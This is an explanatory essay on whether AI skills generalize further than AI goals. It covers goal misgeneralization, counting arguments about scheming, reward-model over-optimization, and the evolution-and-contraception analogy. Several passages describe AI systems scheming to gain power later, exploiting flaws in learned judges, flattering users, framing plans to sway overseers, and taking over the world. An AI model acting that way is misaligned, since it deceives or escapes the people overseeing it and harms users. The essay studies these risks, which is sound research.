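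Policies that score well in training must share certain skills, but they can have different targets. Suppose a delivery robot trains in thousands of varied buildings where the recipient's door is always blue. A policy that goes to the named door gets a perfect score, and so does one that goes to the blue door. If the recipient also always has the newest doormat, a third policy could score perfectly by going to the door with that mat. All three must find lifts and avoid walls to score well, so whichever one training produces will have those skills, but only the first has the intended target.

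A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues use, supports this reply. Roughly, an agent that performs well enough under every change to its environment must have learned an accurate model of how that environment works, and the model's errors shrink as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given. An agent that excels at reaching blue doors in every possible building needs as good a model of buildings as one that excels at reaching named doors, so we can't tell which goal an agent has from the accuracy of its model.

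But the theorem applies to agents that are already competent in every situation, so it can't show that training in a limited set of buildings will produce such an agent. The agent that freezes in new buildings doesn't meet the condition. The theorem also covers only settings in which the agent's choice affects nothing but its own score, though other researchers have partly extended the result. A program that answers questions about the weather fits that description better than a robot that presses lift buttons does.

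The reply therefore depends on how varied the training is. Variety can determine a target as well as a skill. If the training buildings had doors of every color, for example, the blue-door policy would score badly. But almost any new building tests whether the robot can find its way around, even if the engineers didn't plan it, while only a building where the name and the color indicate different doors tests which one the robot is heading for. Engineers who add buildings without thinking about door colors will probably improve the navigation but may leave the target as open as before.

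### Which part of the situation changes

Even a robust skill relies on the world responding to actions roughly as it did in training. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order in a simulated 3D world. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view unchanged and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully around the obstacles. It kept losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards.

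The same agent lost its skill when its view was turned upside down and kept it when the expert was replaced. Its steering relied on what it saw when it moved, which the upside-down view changed. Replacing the expert changed only whether following a partner led to reward.

We can describe the delivery robot's situation by how the building responds to its actions and by which features go with reward. Finding a way to a door depends mostly on how the building responds. If someone waxes the floors, the robot will skid whether it is heading for a name or a color, so its skill fails first. If someone repaints the doors, the wheels and lifts work as before, and the robot crosses the building without trouble but goes to the wrong door.

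The mouse experiments make only the second kind of change. The mouse moves the same way in the test mazes as in the training mazes, but the cheese is no longer always in the corner, so these experiments mostly test which target the mouse learned.

To predict whether an AI's skills or its goals will fail first in a real system, we need to know how its future situations will differ from its training. Skills may have an advantage because they can rely on things that stay the same, such as gravity and arithmetic, while details like the color of the doors vary between buildings. But people also respond to an AI's actions, and they may respond very differently once it has become powerful. If the AI's plans depended on people's trust, its methods of persuasion could then stop working.

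### Counting wrong targets

The inference from "many wrong targets fit the training data" to "training will probably produce a wrong one" is called a *counting argument*. The dispute over it has mostly been about scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the argument that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers with high scores. Carlsmith was most convinced by a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. Carlsmith gave a 25 percent probability of scheming if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

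Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They argued that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they discuss, a network trained on only 992 of these problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

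19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

and nearly all of them get almost every other problem wrong. The network nevertheless learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

A network can represent a function that fits its training data but fails on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do this. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the training data but less than 53 percent accurate on the test, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary training passed close to many of these bad solutions but still reached 98.5 percent on the same test.

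Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probability to every possibility when they have no reason to favor any. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random radius and then a random point along it as the chord's midpoint, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disk. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the chord, and the same is true of choosing an AI's goal at random.

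*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts counting as evidence, but as weaker evidence the less it resembles how people actually train AI. A commenter on the post argued that friendly AIs would be a tiny fraction of possible AIs under nearly any reasonable way of counting, and that this should at least affect our starting estimate, even if most of the work is in figuring out what training does next. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet it isn't very hard for a selection process to produce legs reliably.

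Other critics thought the addition example should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Training picks settings, and simple functions correspond to many more of them. If a network's parameters take up 1,000 bits, a table of memorized answers might use 900 of them. The other 100 could be anything, so 2¹⁰⁰ settings produce that table. If a general rule for addition uses only 100 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings produce it. Counting settings therefore favors the rule by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰, and correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

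This is a good answer to the parody, but it also makes the number of wrong targets much less important. Another commenter gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. If training strongly favors a few simple targets, the important question is whether the intended one is among them, and Byrnes disagrees with Belrose and Pope about that.

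The addition example shows that training avoids bizarre functions. It doesn't show that training picks the intended function when several sensible ones fit, because its test problems were just more sums of the same kind. Both "go to the named door" and "go to the blue door" are sensible targets. A network can probably recognize a color more easily than it can read a name, so its inductive bias could rule out the bizarre targets and still favor the blue door.

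Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that an AI has a precise inner goal that training could get wrong. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. The small black dots around the frog are usually flies, so snapping at dots feeds it just as well, and Fodor concluded that natural selection can't determine which of the two the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope think there is no exact fact about this, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They may be right about the frog's mind, but someone could still test whether it snaps at a passing black pellet. The asymmetry claim is about this kind of behavior, in situations that training didn't cover.

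Byrnes argues that scheming differs from the other cases because almost any goal would give a capable schemer a reason to answer correctly during training. More varied data wouldn't help. In the delivery example, 20 well-chosen deliveries count against the blue-door policy, but no set of training problems would count against a schemer that solved them all to avoid discovery. Byrnes adds that scheming is far beyond simple game-playing agents, and doubts that it is a good way to think about even the most advanced language models. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons why scheming toward a wrong goal isn't a realistic possibility.

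## The opposite claim: that goals are easier to learn than skills

In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, the reverse of the slogan. Millidge was responding to a passing remark about how developers train chatbots. People can't compare millions of answers, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers in place of a person.

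Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made the remark in *RLHF Workflow*. They noted that a chatbot often improves when such a judge labels its new answers, even without new human opinions, and conjectured that the judge "usually generalizes better than the policy". In their own project, a chatbot scored 22.5 percent on a standard test after training on a fixed set of comparisons, and 31.3 percent after three rounds in which the judge ranked fresh answers. This fits the conjecture, but fresh answers could also help simply because they contain the chatbot's current mistakes.

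Millidge used the judge to represent an AI's values and the policy to represent its skill. If the judge works in more situations than the policy, an AI that becomes more capable should still be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

### A small judge on a large model

One of Millidge's arguments is that reward models are small and easy to train. Developers often take a large language model and add a single layer that turns its internal state into a score. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers that represent this state after the model has read a question and an answer, then

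score = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + u₃h₃ + …

and the added layer consists only of the weights u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Dong and colleagues also mention a judge with just 0.4 billion parameters that was good enough to help train a much larger chatbot.

But the added layer can be small because the large model under it does most of the processing needed to understand the answer, and training usually adjusts the large model too. The size of the whole judge does matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges of various sizes. With one kind of judge, a story-writing model of 4 billion parameters kept getting better as its judge grew from 4 billion to 14 billion. They caution that this doesn't show judging to be harder than writing. Still, the result suggests that a tiny scoring layer is weak evidence that judging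 is easy.

A bigger problem is that the judge and the policy are usually separate, and developers release only the policy. Suppose the engineers' judge looks at a photo of each delivery and can read the nameplate correctly in any building. In the training buildings, the right name is always on the blue door, so the judge gives full marks to a robot that goes by color. In the new building, the same robot leaves the parcel at a stranger's door. The judge would give that delivery zero, but it is no longer in use, so its perfect generalization doesn't correct the robot.

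The engineers could instead build the judge into the robot and have the robot score each possible plan before setting off. Millidge thinks it is trivial to make an agent that plans explicitly choose its plans by a given standard, but admits not fully understanding how to instill values in the part of an agent that acts on learned habits. But with a built-in judge, the robot will search for whatever plan the judge scores highest, even if that score is a mistake.

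### Optimizing against a learned judge

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in a judge and gets the top score even though it is worthless. If a developer samples 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be worthless about one time in 1,000. With 10,000 samples, it will be worthless about 63 percent of the time. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but sampling more answers makes it more likely that one exploits the flaw. This is usually called *over-optimization*.

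Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting one reward model stand in for human raters and training other judges on its verdicts. As they optimized a chatbot against one of these judges, its score from the stand-in rose at first and then fell. For chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, the curve was roughly

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

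where R is the gain in the stand-in's score, d measures how far the chatbot's behavior has moved from where it started, and α and β depend on the judge's size and training data. On this formula, the gain peaks at some distance and disappears entirely at about 2.7 times that distance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

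More data makes a judge safer to optimize against, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the true gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K, the amount that the chatbot's behavior may change (d² in the formula above). The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

so once K exceeds about log M, further optimization can't be relied on to help and may do harm. They tested the part about data by raising M from 600 to 300,000, with a model of 70 billion parameters standing in for people. The best gain followed √log M closely, and √log M rises by only about 40 percent when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold. A curve based on log M fit nearly as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

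Making a judge more accurate on a fixed test may not help either. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, some judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, and others just named a winner. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained by the less accurate judge reached a higher peak rating, according to a larger reference judge. One model trained by a reasoning judge climbed to a rating of 803, then dropped to 501 as training continued. On the usual Elo scale, a drop that large means the later version would lose about 85 percent of its comparisons with the earlier one. These results don't firmly establish which kind of judge trains better models, because the reference judge also named winners without reasoning in writing first, and a small check with a different judge was inconclusive.

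Millidge anticipated part of this, allowing that a policy optimized against a judge without restraint might find the judge's weak points. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the chatbot's score from its judge at a given distance from that behavior, but did not measurably improve its score from the stand-in for human raters.

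### Judges in unfamiliar settings

Recent experiments on how well judges generalize have had mixed results. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two judges made from the same language model with the same data. One used an added scoring layer. The other, an *implicit* reward model, based its score on how much training had changed the model's probability of writing the answer. The judge with the scoring layer did better when the researchers reworded or translated the answers, but the implicit judge did as well or better when the subject changed to math or code. Which judge generalized better depended on what changed, as with the robot's waxed floors and repainted doors.

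*Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a judge that learns to separate AI agents' successful attempts at tasks from failed ones. On its accuracy scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. After training on attempts by one agent, the judge averaged 0.795 on attempts by an unfamiliar agent. Training on two agents raised this to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it achieved on familiar agents. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, however, it did no better than an untrained version.

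In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a judge that reasoned in writing outperformed one that only output a number, and its advantage grew as the problems became less like those in training. On AIME24, a set of hard math contest problems, the reasoning judge's error was less than half the other judge's. Since the reasoning judge works through the problem much as a problem-solver would, its success is partly due to skill.

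These experiments compare judges with other judges. To test the conjecture that started Millidge's argument, someone would have to put a judge and a policy through the same changes and see which fails first.

### Assuming the worst

Millidge also argues that an uncertain judge can easily stay safe by assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad. This misses some opportunities but is seldom disastrous. An agent that is unsure how to act has no such fallback, because reaching a particular outcome in an unpredictable world takes the right amount of exploration and the right precautions.

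This has some support. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimization. They also cite a theoretical result that a policy trained on a plain estimate of the reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data covers the right cases.

But pessimism protects a judge only where the judge can detect its own uncertainty. A flawed judge may give its top score to a worthless answer with complete confidence. A judge trained only on deliveries where the name and the color agree may be fully confident in the stranger's blue door, because it looks just like the correct doors did. Pessimism also requires a safe alternative. A delivery robot can stop in the hallway, but an AI running a power grid has to choose an action.

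### Checking and producing

Millidge also argues from the general principle that checking is easier than producing. Verifying a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and Millidge thinks recognizing a good outcome is likewise easier than bringing it about.

Razin and colleagues tested a clear case of this gap using *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every network. The researchers trained an implicit judge to tell valid routes from invalid ones. It was 99.3 percent accurate on new networks, but the same model couldn't produce any valid routes.

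They also proved that this is possible in general. If p₀ is the probability that the model would write an answer before training and p is the probability afterwards, the implicit judge's score for that answer is β ln(p/p₀), where β is a fixed number. The judge can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the probability of a correct answer by no more than e^(δ/β). If that factor is 10 and the model originally found a valid route once in a billion attempts, it can become a perfect judge and still find one only once in 100 million attempts.

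So a network can learn to judge without learning to produce, as Millidge's argument requires. But anyone can check whether a route is valid by applying a definition, and a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Judging whether a plan is good requires predicting its consequences, which is a skill.

People's judgments also don't provide a single standard to check against. A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more*, Kumar's list of arguments, points out that what people say they want differs from what they prefer in hindsight, how happy they report being and what they choose, and that all of these change over time. The commenter adds that people often can't tell where a problem occurred even afterwards, which makes a judge's mistakes hard to fix.

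Fiction is a good test because no program can verify that a story is good. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge was trained on Reddit votes, and it matched 79 percent of the votes on stories outside its training data. In one experiment, when the story-writing model's ratings peaked, 94 percent of its stories began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time can't detect that nearly all the others share that opening.

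### Critics and children

Millidge's remaining arguments are about people. Far more people can criticize an outcome than can produce a better one, and few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

These examples show that it can be easier to have a goal than to achieve it. But a child who wants sweets for dinner has a goal that may not be the one the parents intended. The asymmetry claim compares an AI's goal with the one its trainers intended, so the closer parallel is whether children reliably want what their parents want them to want.

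A goal can also be easy to learn without generalizing far. The delivery robot might learn to head for blue doors in an afternoon and need months to master stairs, but heading for blue doors would still be the wrong goal.

### Pointing at human values

Another argument is that a capable AI has to learn about human values anyway, because it can't predict people without understanding what they care about. Millidge expects models to learn this from ordinary training on text, with almost no extra effort. A commenter on Byrnes's essay lists some of the training data for language models: millions of personal anecdotes along with other people's reactions, court decisions, and thousands of books of philosophy. If a model already represents what people want, training only has to direct the model's motivation toward that representation.

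*The Pointers Problem* describes a version of this called a *compressed pointer*. Like Christiano's corrigible agent, the AI aims to serve people's goals before it knows much about them, so its own goal can be much simpler than human values.

The claim that goals are easier to learn than skills is a reply to Yudkowsky's argument that general competence has a simple structure and alignment doesn't. His argument can be stated in terms of *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify something. A few principles of good reasoning might produce competence in many fields, while human values seem to be a long list of particulars that no short formula covers. If training favors short descriptions, it should produce competence more easily than alignment.

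With a pointer, the calculation changes. If W is the AI's model of the world, then

bits for an aligned AI = bits for W + bits to pick out human values within W

and the AI needs W to be competent in any case. If W contains about a million concepts and human values are one of them, about 20 bits are enough to pick them out, because 2²⁰ is about a million. However complicated human values are, it takes no more bits to point at them than at blue doors.

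"What my trainers want" and "what my trainers will reward" would each take about 20 bits to specify, and the second fits the training data at least as well. So the pointer argument is a good answer to the claim that human values are too complicated to instill, but it gives no reason to expect training to instill them rather than an equally simple rival. Simplicity does favor skill, as Bushnaq notes in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, because the world is in a sense simple and the simplest algorithm that fits the training data will contain a good description of it.

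The order in which a model learns things might matter too. If it comes to favor kindness and honesty before it has a clear concept of its trainers' wishes, it may end up with a fixed list of things it likes. Unlike a pointer to those wishes, the list wouldn't update when the trainers changed their minds.

Engineers might also try to set the pointer directly. One of Byrnes's proposals is roughly to get a trained AI to think about human flourishing, then adjust its *critic*, the part that evaluates its thoughts, to value that as highly as possible. Byrnes says such ideas are not completely certain to cause human extinction, but hesitates to claim much more.

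### How much the AI does on its own

Byrnes suggests in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much an AI learns and acts without supervision. In Byrnes's example of the optimists' case, a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. So if people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things nobody knows how to do yet, and the AI can ask when it is unsure. This works well as long as people see each new idea in time to give feedback on it. Most people were using language models that way when Byrnes wrote in early 2025.

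Pessimists are thinking of an AI that comes up with ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them for a long time by itself. Such an AI creates its own unfamiliar situations. For example, a delivery robot like this might realize that painting the nearest door blue itself is quicker than crossing the building. That option never came up in training, so training never settled whether it counts as a delivery. Each discovery creates more options that training didn't cover. The feedback argument then applies, because experiments and logic still correct the AI's skills but not its goal.

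Optimists can reply that people will stay involved at every step, but Byrnes doubts this will last, because developers will eventually build AIs that can judge and extend their own ideas. People who hope that AI will make alignment researchers ten times as productive, or replace them, are already assuming that such AIs will exist. Keeping people involved also helps less when the AI understands something they don't. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes points out that an AI has a lot of freedom to present a plan in ways that make it seem good or bad.

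Another reply is that an obedient AI would use its new abilities only on the problems people give it, and would stay obedient. Byrnes, who leans pessimistic overall, considers this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", but thinks obedience might not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in Byrnes's view, the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs any benefit. An AI that takes its values from what people currently want has no reason to object. An AI that would talk people out of such research needs values from some other source, and being able to learn human preferences doesn't give it one.

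Byrnes's distinction explains much of the disagreement, but over-optimization can occur without autonomous learning. The story-writing model fell from 803 to 501 during ordinary training, while a judge compared its new stories at every step. The judge stayed the same as the stories changed, so nothing corrected the judge's mistakes. Close supervision would have helped only if somebody had also been checking the judge.

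## Evolution and contraception

People evolved to enjoy sweetness when sweet foods were usually nourishing, and they still enjoy it in sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to human motivation in general. Natural selection favored traits that spread people's genes, but once people became far more capable than their ancestors, they used some of that capability to invent contraception. This is the main historical example used to support the asymmetry claim, and critics have disputed nearly every step of it.

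*Inclusive genetic fitness* is a measure of how far an organism's genes spread through its own descendants and those of its relatives. A woman shares about half of her genes with her child and about a quarter with a niece or nephew, so saving the lives of two of her sister's children does roughly as much for her genes as raising one more child of her own. Genes that lead to such behavior become more common without anyone having to understand why.

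The observation that people don't aim at fitness is older than its use in arguments about AI. Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*, which Econlib (2010) quotes, explains that natural selection mostly gave people a love of sex and then a love of the resulting babies, rather than an overwhelming conscious desire to have children. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) similarly points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that the brain makes sex enjoyable whether or not it could produce a child.

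### The four premises

The analogy runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favored genes that raised their carriers' inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced people with drives for particular things, such as sex, food and the care of children. In ancestral conditions, following these drives usually led to surviving descendants, but none of them is a drive for fitness itself.
3. Human skill then spread far beyond ancestral conditions. People landed on the Moon, though their ancestors had never faced selection for rocket engineering.
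4. People used their skill to satisfy the old drives while preventing births, and those who learned about fitness did not adopt it as their goal.

If all four are true, human skill has generalized further than the pursuit of fitness has. Each part has a counterpart in AI training.

| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection favors genes that spread. | Gradient descent favors behavior that earns reward. |
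| People have drives for sex, food and the care of children. | The AI pursues proxies that went along with reward in training. |
| People master things their ancestors never encountered. | The AI becomes competent in situations outside its training distribution. |
| People have sex and use contraception. | The AI satisfies its proxies in ways that defeat the intended target. |

Contraception separates the sex drive from pregnancy. If a couple has sex n times a year, and each time has a small probability p of leading to a pregnancy, they can expect roughly n × p pregnancies a year. When people had little control over p, a stronger sex drive raised n and so raised the number of pregnancies. Contraception brings p close to zero without reducing n.

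Engineers also have an intended target, which may differ from the reward they give. Natural selection has no intentions, so we can't use the analogy to judge whether a reward captures what engineers want. It can only illustrate how a system may come to pursue something other than what its training selected for.

### Squirrels, sugar and sucralose

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares uses this analogy in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their online supplement to the chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains why selection would produce drives instead of a desire for fitness. A squirrel that wanted only to spread its genes would have to understand that winter is coming, that food will be scarce and that it must survive to mate. Squirrels needed to store food long before they had brains that could work this out. An urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve,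 and it worked, even though some studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of what they hide.

People's tastes evolved in a similar way. Their ancestors had to eat before anyone understood nutrition, so natural selection made them enjoy the taste of sugar rather than the idea of a healthy meal. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts that people with more control over their surroundings later made sucralose, which satisfies the desire for sweetness but provides no energy. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology improved.

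Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training works the same way, because gradient descent keeps whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior right away. They suggest that chatbots have acquired something like a basic urge to flatter, much as squirrels have an urge to hide nuts, and that this urge harms users at risk of psychosis. An AI with more power over its surroundings than it had in training might find that drugging people is the best way to get them to express happiness. Or it might have acquired a preference that is best satisfied by something as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

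They also argue that the values people ended up with depended on accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, they guess that empathy arose partly because early humans used their own brains as templates for predicting other people, which would explain why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn to predict people some other way. On this view, AI training could produce competent behavior without kindness, much as engineers can build a strong robot arm without blood.

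The food examples are in one way better than contraception, because most people agree that a diet of sweets is bad for them. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even when it conflicts with their cravings. People value health as well as sweetness, so new knowledge can move their behavior back toward what selection favored as well as away from it.

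### Do small families spread genes?

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the worldwide average at about 2.25 births per woman, down from about 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run, and more than half of all countries are below that. The UN's *World Family Planning 2022* estimated that about 966 million women, roughly half of those of reproductive age, were using contraception in 2021.

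These figures don't yet show that people are failing to spread their genes. Parents with two children can give each one more attention, schooling and money than parents with eight. If those children then do much better at raising families of their own, a small family might eventually lead to more descendants. Biologists have found that some birds do best by laying fewer eggs than they could.

*Does observed fertility maximize fitness among New Mexican men?* (Hillard Kaplan and colleagues, 1995) tested whether men have the number of children that gives them the most grandchildren, using interviews with about 7,000 men in Albuquerque. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, but the men with the most children still had the most grandchildren. The typical family was therefore far smaller than the size that would have maximized grandchildren.

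In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed families for longer, tracing the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born from 1915 to 1929. Small families predicted greater socioeconomic success across four generations, especially for families that were already well off, but did not predict more descendants. Both studies are observational, and they cover only a few generations in two rich countries, so they can't show what happens over a thousand years. Still, they are good evidence that people who limit their families are giving up fitness for something else they value.

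Sperm donation is a simpler test. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would put enormous effort into donating, since donating is easy and other people raise the children. Byrnes remarks that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate. A few men have gone to great lengths to father children this way, and some have committed crimes to do so, but most men show no interest.

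### Caring about children

Soares defends the fourth premise in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) with imaginary offers. One would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, without making you less attractive to potential partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. In a harsher offer, you would be killed and replaced by something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, which most people would find abhorrent.

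Many people care deeply about having children, which seems close to caring about genetic fitness. Soares asks in reply whether parents would feel they had lost nearly everything of value if their children moved to silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. Most parents would presumably still love them. Loving children and spreading genes have almost always gone together, but technology could separate them, as contraception separated sex from pregnancy.

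*Some humans are fitness maximizers* began as a rebuttal to Soares, and its author later marked it as deprecated. The discussion it started distinguished evolutionary explanations from people's own reasons. Evolution may explain why a mother loves her child, but she doesn't love the child because she has calculated the effect on her genes.

Soares claims that people aren't fitness maximizers, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He also makes the stronger claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be very good. He argues that a powerful AI would look for extreme cases, and that the best outcomes by two similar standards are often far apart because the best outcome tends to be an extreme case and concepts differ most at the extremes.

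This second claim needs much more support than the first. People have not pursued their love of children to the exclusion of everything else, and some of what they want still limits what they do. Soares mentions the hope that an AI living among other intelligent beings would face the same pressures that gave people niceness and honesty. He calls this wishful thinking but defers the argument.

### Was fitness ever the goal?

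Kaj Sotala objects to the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Sotala's example is a person who breeds moths to be pale. There are 100 moths, and a single gene with a light version and a dark version controls their color. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 that have one of each and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, then

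fitness of the light version = 5,400 copies ÷ 120 copies = 45

fitness of the dark version = 2,600 copies ÷ 80 copies = 32.5

The breeder is selecting for pale moths, and the fitness numbers measure how strongly, so it would be strange to describe the breeder as selecting for fitness. Sotala argues that natural selection is similar, except that the favored trait keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England when factories blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again after the pollution fell. Some bacteria gain by making a toxin and its antidote while their neighbors are vulnerable. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favors bacteria that don't make it.

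On this view, evolution selected human ancestors for specific behaviors, including caring for their young, and people still do them. The motives that can compete with having children are also old. Sotala cites anthropologists who found that some foraging societies limited their families through infanticide. One field study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded it after 54 of 141 births. Children were a burden to foragers but useful workers for farmers, who generally had larger families. Modern people may be weighing children against their other desires much as their ancestors did, and contraception lets them have fewer children without breaking the taboos that farming societies developed.

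Sotala concludes that the human example, if it shows anything about AI, is mildly encouraging. People have competing drives because selection favored several things. An AI whose trainers consistently rewarded care for human well-being and nothing else might keep that goal more reliably than people keep theirs.

A commenter replied that the traits change but the explanation for them stays the same. Selection favored dark moths in blackened cities because birds ate fewer of them, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection favors than any particular color is. Training game-playing AIs is similar. When AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, trained against copies of itself, a tactic that beat weak opponents could stop working as the opponents improved, but the program was still learning to win. The commenter also pointed out that the argument doesn't require human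 drives to have changed, because it claims only that the same drives now have different consequences.

Sotala accepted that last point, and it is enough for the comparison with AI. Even a constant reward doesn't guarantee that a system learns the intended target, as the delivery robot's blue doors illustrate. But Sotala's objection does improve the description of what happened to people. If selection favored caring for children, it is false that people no longer care about what selection favored. More accurately, people kept many of their ancestors' drives, and some of those drives now contribute much less to reproduction.

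### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that the fourth premise is true of individuals but unimportant. If success means making many copies of human genes, humanity is an enormous success, and Cannell gives it a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually caused species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out this way, and nobody has found any.

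Cannell adds that selection doesn't require every individual to maximize fitness. In many species, most individuals leave no offspring. Human reproduction depends on several overlapping motives, so the species continues even when some of those motives fail in many people.

One reply is that natural selection doesn't favor large populations as such. It favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals. The difference matters when a gene helps its carriers at everyone else's expense, as a commenter on the essay who goes by TekhneMakre explained. To put numbers on the idea, let p be the fraction of a population that carries such a gene. Suppose that

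offspring of each non-carrier = 1.5 − p

offspring of each carrier = 1.1 × (1.5 − p)

Carriers always leave 10 percent more offspring, so the gene spreads until nearly everyone has it. By then the average number of offspring has fallen from 1.5 to about 0.55, and the population is dying out. This outcome is a success for the gene if measured by relative frequency, but a failure for the species by Cannell's standard. Cannell responds that selection also acts between groups, so other groups will replace those that such genes ruin. TekhneMakre agrees that this happens but thinks that nearly all of human design came from competition between genes within a species.

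The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre gave what seems to be a better reply. People built farms and hospitals because they wanted to eat and live, and for a while this also multiplied their genes. Almost any goal would lead an intelligent species to acquire resources and power, so the population boom is little evidence of what people will do with that power once survival is secure. Similarly, a company might be pleased with an AI that earns it a lot of money while the AI still depends on the company. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), which also defends humanity's record, argued that if intelligent species are good at continuing to exist, that suggests AIs will be too, but not that they will do what people want.

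Cannell's argument also depends on there being many AIs. Some people have no children and others have ten, but the average across many people is more predictable than the number any one person has. Cannell accepts that the comparison fails if a single AI takes over the world. That would be like one medieval person gaining magical powers, and Cannell gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still do well by the standard of genetic fitness.

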